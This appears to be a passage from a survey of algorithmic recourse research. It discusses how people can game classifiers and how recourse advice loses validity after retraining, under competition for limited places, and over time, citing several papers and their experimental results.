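A change can also satisfy a classifier without improving the thing it predicts. De Toni, Teso and colleagues (2024), in *Time Can Invalidate Algorithmic Recourse*, imagine a university that admits students partly on how many books their family owns. Buying 1,000 books would help an applicant get in, but it would not make her a better student unless she read them. Researchers call the first kind of change gaming, and call a change that affects the real outcome an improvement.

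An applicant who only wants a loan may not mind whether she gets it by gaming the classifier or by becoming more likely to repay. But if gaming gets her a loan she cannot repay, she is worse off than before, and once enough gamed loans go unpaid, the lender will retrain the classifier.

Avasarala, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *The Role of Causality in Algorithmic Recourse*, model this cycle. A lender scores people by adding up weighted features, and recommends the action with the best balance between a higher score and lower effort. If effort grows with the square of the change, the best action is:

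a = (κ/2) × C⁻¹ × G × w

Here w holds the lender's weights, G describes how a change in one feature affects the others, C describes how hard each feature is to change, and κ sets how strongly people respond. The formula doesn't account for whether the action makes repayment more likely. If opening unused credit cards and saving more money are equally easy and raise the score equally, the lender recommends equal amounts of each.

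The lender then retrains on the changed features and outcomes, which changes the weights and therefore the advice. Avasarala and colleagues look for a stable model, one that retraining would leave unchanged. They prove that repeated retraining reaches such a model if people respond weakly enough, but for their datasets the proof covers only κ below about 0.00000001. In simulations on Taiwanese credit card data, retraining settled within a few rounds at every strength they tried. On partly synthetic loan data, it failed to settle when κ was 5, 10 or 15. As κ rose, a model trained without regard to people's responses did increasingly worse than the stable one.

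The paper concludes that taking causes into account reduces the incentive to game. Its main experiments are only indirect evidence for this, because they measure prediction error and which features people act on, not how much of the rise in scores is gaming. The model is also very simple, with a formula that doesn't include the person's own features, so everyone gets the same advice, even people with high scores. If the lender's score included a constant term, ordinary retraining could absorb such a uniform shift by changing only the constant. The analysis also assumes the causal diagram is known.

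A more direct remedy is improvement-focused recourse, which earlier researchers developed and *Performative Validity of Recourse Explanations* compares with causal recourse. They differ in what has to be likely after the action:

- Causal recourse: P(she is accepted, given her features and the action) ≥ t
- Improvement-focused recourse: P(she is qualified, given her features and the action) ≥ t

An applicant who becomes qualified will probably be accepted if the classifier is accurate, but she may still be refused if it isn't. Suggesting only changes that would make her qualified also rules out any easy option that would just raise her score, and it requires the lender to know what causes repayment and how the features affect one another.

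### When many people follow the advice

Gaming can also stop a suggested change from working once many people do it. *Performative Validity of Recourse Explanations*, presented at the NeurIPS conference in 2025, gives the example of a company that screens applicants for programming jobs. Its classifier favours people with a master's degree and people who are active on GitHub, a site where programmers share code. A degree is a cause of being qualified, because studying teaches people to program, whereas GitHub activity is an effect, because good programmers tend to share code. If the company advises rejected applicants to be more active, they can use a tool that posts trivial changes every day. If many do this, activity stops indicating skill, so the retrained classifier may give it no weight and reject them again.

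The paper's main theorem assumes that there are no unmeasured common causes and that the company retrains as well as possible on any mixture of old and new applicants. Advice can then invalidate itself in only two ways:

- It tells people to change an effect of the outcome.
- The decision or the advice depends on an effect, even if the advice is to change a cause.

In the proof, retraining changes the prediction for an accepted profile only if it helps the company to know that some people with that profile got there by following advice. If the profile already includes everything relevant, the prediction stays the same.

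Advice to change a real cause can fail, as an example in the paper shows. Half of the applicants have a degree. Everyone also has a level of autonomy, spread evenly between 0 and 1, which the company cannot measure. To be qualified, applicants need autonomy above 0.55, or above 0.45 if they have a degree. All degree holders are active on GitHub, but among people without a degree, only the qualified ones are. The company invites people whose profile gives them at least a 50% chance of being qualified, so it rejects those with neither a degree nor GitHub activity.

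| People with a degree and GitHub activity | Share qualified |
|---|---|
| Had the degree originally | 55% |
| Got it after being rejected | 18% |
| Both, when reapplicants make up a fifth of the training data | 43% |

The degree does help, since none of the rejected people were qualified before and 18% are now. But the company could infer from their lack of GitHub activity that their autonomy was at most 0.55, and it can't infer this from their new profile. After retraining, the company rejects everyone with a degree and GitHub activity, including people who had both all along.

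The paper identifies two conditions under which advice to change only causes is safe. One is that the unmeasured influences take new values with each application, as a person's mood might. The other is, roughly, that the combined unmeasured influences can be inferred from a person's features equally well before and after the change, which is true in many simple additive models. If neither condition holds, the only general remedy is to stop using effects in the classifier, which could make it considerably less accurate.

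Neither condition makes it safe to change an effect. Suppose a psychiatric hospital grants days out based on a patient's general risk score and a quick examination of their mood that day. If rejected patients learn to give better answers, the examination becomes a less accurate measure of their real risk. The hospital then starts to rely on the general score and again refuses patients with a poor score.

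The experiments used five kinds of artificial data and a model of college grades fitted to real admissions data. Each had one cause and one effect. When people followed ordinary counterfactuals or causal recourse, retraining the classifier sharply reduced their acceptance rate, by nearly 80% in the college example. When they followed improvement-focused recourse, retraining did not reduce their acceptance rate in any of the six settings.

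However, the researchers had deliberately made the effect easier to change than the cause, so both methods that failed always recommended changing the effect. The experiments show how badly such advice can fail, but not how often real lenders would give it. The simulated retraining also used the true outcomes of everyone who reapplied. A real lender sees repayments only from people it funds, so it might take longer to notice that a feature no longer helps predict repayment.

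If a lender promised to honour its original advice, as Wachter and colleagues suggested, it would bear the cost itself. In the degree example, the company would have to interview a group of reapplicants, 82% of whom were unqualified.

### When places are limited

Even if the scoring never changes, good advice can fail when too many people follow it. Suppose a lender can fund four of ten applicants, and the top four have scores of 90, 80, 70 and 60. It tells the other six to reach 60, and they all do. Three applicants are above 60, which leaves one loan for the seven with exactly 60. Each of the six who followed the advice has a one-in-seven chance. If the lender instead told just two of them to reach 75, both would get loans, but the applicants with scores of 70 and 60 would lose theirs.

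Jabbari develops a method that chooses both whom to advise and what score each person should aim for, allowing for the rise in the threshold. It minimises:

average cost − λ × validity

Validity here is the share of all initially rejected people who are accepted once the threshold has moved, and λ sets how much extra effort a higher share is worth. Each person also has a limit on effort. Jabbari tested the method on four real datasets and two artificial ones, usually with places for 40% of people.

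People told to reach the original threshold spent effort but had hardly better chances than people given no advice. A single higher target for everyone worked better, and usually gave the best trade-off between validity and effort when the lender aimed for low or moderate validity. Personal targets achieved the highest validity but required more effort. With Californian income data, raising the effort limit from 0.25 to 1.5 increased the validity of personal targets from 9.6% to 51.4%, while the average effort rose from 0.05 to 1.11. At the higher limit, a single target achieved about the same validity with an effort of 0.61.

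Choosing whom to advise prevented a lot of wasted effort. In one of the artificial datasets, giving the same targets to everyone who could reach them, instead of a selected group, raised the average effort by half and more than doubled the effort spent on unsuccessful changes. Validity rose only from 13.9% to 14.4%.

This efficiency leaves some rejected people without advice. Among people in a census dataset who could have reached the original threshold, the method advised 84% of the men but only 67% of the women. Acceptance rose by 23 percentage points among initially rejected men and 11 among initially rejected women. The method had no fairness requirement and, given these gaps, seems to need one.

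Validity can also rise without more people getting loans, because the number of places is fixed and each newly accepted person displaces someone else. Jabbari counts the costs and successes of people who were initially rejected, but not the losses of those they displace. With 40 places for 100 people, even perfect advice could get at most 40 of the 60 rejected people accepted, and only by displacing everyone who had a place before.

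Jabbari's method assumes that everyone follows the advice. In a simulation on the German credit data where only half of the people followed it, total effort halved but validity fell only from 31% to 21%, because those who acted faced less competition. A lender that expects few people to follow its advice could therefore set lower targets.

### When time passes

Advice can go out of date even if nobody else follows it. For example, the earlier applicant with a debt of 8 has to keep it at 10 or below while he raises his income to 40. If rising prices add 1 to his debt each year and the raise takes three years, his debt will reach 11 and the lender will reject him again, although its rule has not changed.

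De Toni and colleagues study trends of this kind. They prove that the best advice for a group of similar people stays the best if the statistical pattern of people's features is stable over time. If there is a trend, other advice may become better. A common precaution is to recommend a somewhat larger change than necessary, but for any fixed margin, some trend will eventually make it too small. They also prove that nobody can work out the exact future effect of an action on one person unless chance plays no part in how that person's features develop.

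To address this, they forecast the person's features for the date she expects to reapply, then search for a change that works across the range of forecasts. They compared this with three methods that include a safety margin but no forecast. The table gives the share of recommendations that succeeded on a simulated loan dataset with trends in income.

| Method | At the end of the known data | 10 steps later | 50 steps later |
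|---|---|---|---|
| Treats features as independent | 91% | 54% | 17% |
| Causal, for the individual | 92% | 65% | 24% |
| Causal, for similar people | 78% | 60% | 39% |
| Causal, for similar people, with a forecast | 82% | 89% | 72% |

The forecast helped a good deal here, partly because it led the method to recommend changes to income, the feature with the trend, while the other methods tended to recommend changes to savings. But the method's success rate at 50 steps varied widely between runs, with a standard deviation of 41 percentage points. On census data, one of the methods without a forecast did just as well. A bad forecast can be worse than none. On the COMPAS data, the forecast underestimated the trend, and after 50 steps the advice based on it succeeded 78% of the time, compared with 87% for the best method without a forecast. De Toni and colleagues added the trends to all three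 datasets themselves, so the results don't show how quickly real advice stops working.

They reject giving the applicant new advice when she reapplies, because following it would take more time and it too could expire before she finished. This is a good argument against waiting until the second refusal to update the advice, but a lender could update it while she is still acting on the original. Updated advice would be much easier to follow for someone paying off a debt, who can adjust a monthly repayment, than for someone halfway through a degree.

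Ceccon, Radanović and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning for Durable Algorithmic Recourse*, simulate both delay and competition. New applicants arrive in every round, the highest scorers get the available places, and the rest receive advice. Some of those refused give up, especially after several refusals or when the suggested changes are difficult. Others make only some of the changes or wait before reapplying. A program learns by trial and error what score to recommend so that reaching it will still be enough to get a place for a chosen number of rounds.

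They judge advice by two measures:

- Reliability is the share of people accepted among those who carried out the advice and reapplied.
- Feasibility is the share of advised people who carry out the advice and reapply.

Advice to reach the latest threshold, including advice from Ustun and colleagues' method, had a reliability of about 40%. The new program could reach 95%, mainly by recommending higher scores, so fewer people managed to carry out the advice. Feasibility fell further as the period grew from one round to five, most steeply when features were hard to change.

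Ceccon and colleagues describe their advice as guaranteed for the chosen period, but 95% is an average over simulated applicants, so one in twenty of those who followed the advice would still be refused. The program also needs many rounds of training. If a lender trained it on real applicants, the early ones would get poor advice, although past records might provide some of the training instead. The simulation treats features as independent, so it doesn't account for a new job resetting length of employment.
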